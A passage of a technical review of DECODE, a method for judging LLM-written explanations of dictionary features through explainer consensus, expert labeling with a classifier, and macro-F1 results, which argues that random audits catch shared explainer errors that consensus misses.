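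DECODE also measures how far the three explainers agree. It splits the explanations into phrases and groups similar ones. Each explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. If group $k$ contains phrases from $E_k$ explainers with a combined weight of $w_k$, the consensus is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{2}\,w_k$$

Suppose all three explainers describe the buffer feature as "the concept of a buffer". The consensus is 1, even though they all omit *Buffy*. If one explainer adds *Buffy* as a second phrase, its explanation improves, but the consensus falls to 0.83.

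Experts answer three questions. They first look for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as a feature for words beginning with "sta" that leaves out "state" because "state" has its own feature. Then they judge whether the explanations of the remaining features are adequate. If an explanation is inadequate, they decide whether the explainers missed a pattern in spelling or in context, or whether the activations have no clear pattern. A classifier is trained on the experts' labels and then labels the other features. For the last two questions, it uses the scores, the consensus and activation statistics. It selects typical cases for the experts to label first, then cases where its confidence is low, and finally cases where its confidence is high but two other classifiers give a different answer.

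Three experts tried this in three-hour sessions. They spent about two hours of each session on the labeling itself and gave between 138 and 168 labels each. Judging whether a feature's explanations were adequate took them 45 to 56 seconds on average. To evaluate the results, one of the paper's authors labeled the 233 features for which at least one expert had given a final category, with written reasons from Claude Opus 4.8 as an aid. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories:

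| Source of labels | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| thresholds on scores and feature similarity | 0.36 |
| one expert's session, with the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| only the labels an expert gave by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| only the classifier's labels | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| all three experts combined | 0.62 |

The human labels were clearly useful. The thresholds classified 58 percent of the features without a clear pattern as well explained, while the experts' sessions recognized 67 to 87 percent of such features. But the 0.62 for the combined group can't be extended to the whole dictionary. At least one expert labeled each of the 233 features, so the figure includes no classifier labels, while the other 16,151 features have only classifier labels. The classifier's own figures may be too pessimistic, because DECODE deliberately selected many difficult features. The paper also acknowledges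 that the reference is one author's reading of the categories.

### Why consensus is weaker than a random audit

Kim and colleagues accept that explainers may agree because they share a bias, and they use the scores as a second check. But Llama, which produced the fuzzing and detection scores, was also one of the explainers. DECODE's detection and embedding scores compare active texts with random inactive ones, and its fuzzing score compares correct marks with random marks within active texts. None of the three is likely to reveal that an explanation is slightly too broad, so this error can pass every check if all the explainers make it.

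Showing the consensus to experts can also influence them. One expert read it before the examples. For one feature, this expert saw "missing", found few matches and marked the explanations as inadequate, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The expert also reversed decisions on two other features. The two experts who looked at the examples first made no such reversals.

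A random audit can find errors even when the explainers all make the same mistake. If 10 percent of the features with full consensus had wrong explanations, a random sample of 50 of them would include at least one error 99.5 percent of the time, though people would still have to recognize it. One of the experts asked for a similar audit, using a random sample of the features that the classifier had labeled with confidence.

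Such a sample could also correct DECODE's totals. After the first expert's session, DECODE counted 51 percent of all features as well explained. Suppose people audited 200 randomly chosen features and found 40 percent well explained, while DECODE had counted 52 percent of the same 200. With a weight of 1, the corrected total would be 51 + (40 − 52), or 39 percent.

For an estimate like this, judging more features once is better than judging fewer features twice. If real differences between features and the raters' noise both have a variance of 1, the average of one judgment on each of 200 features has a variance of 2/200, while the average of two judgments on each of 100 features has a variance of 1.5/100, which is 50% higher. A few features still need a second rater to measure the noise. Decisions about single features need more judgments on each feature, and Kim and colleagues suggest sending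 borderline cases to additional experts.
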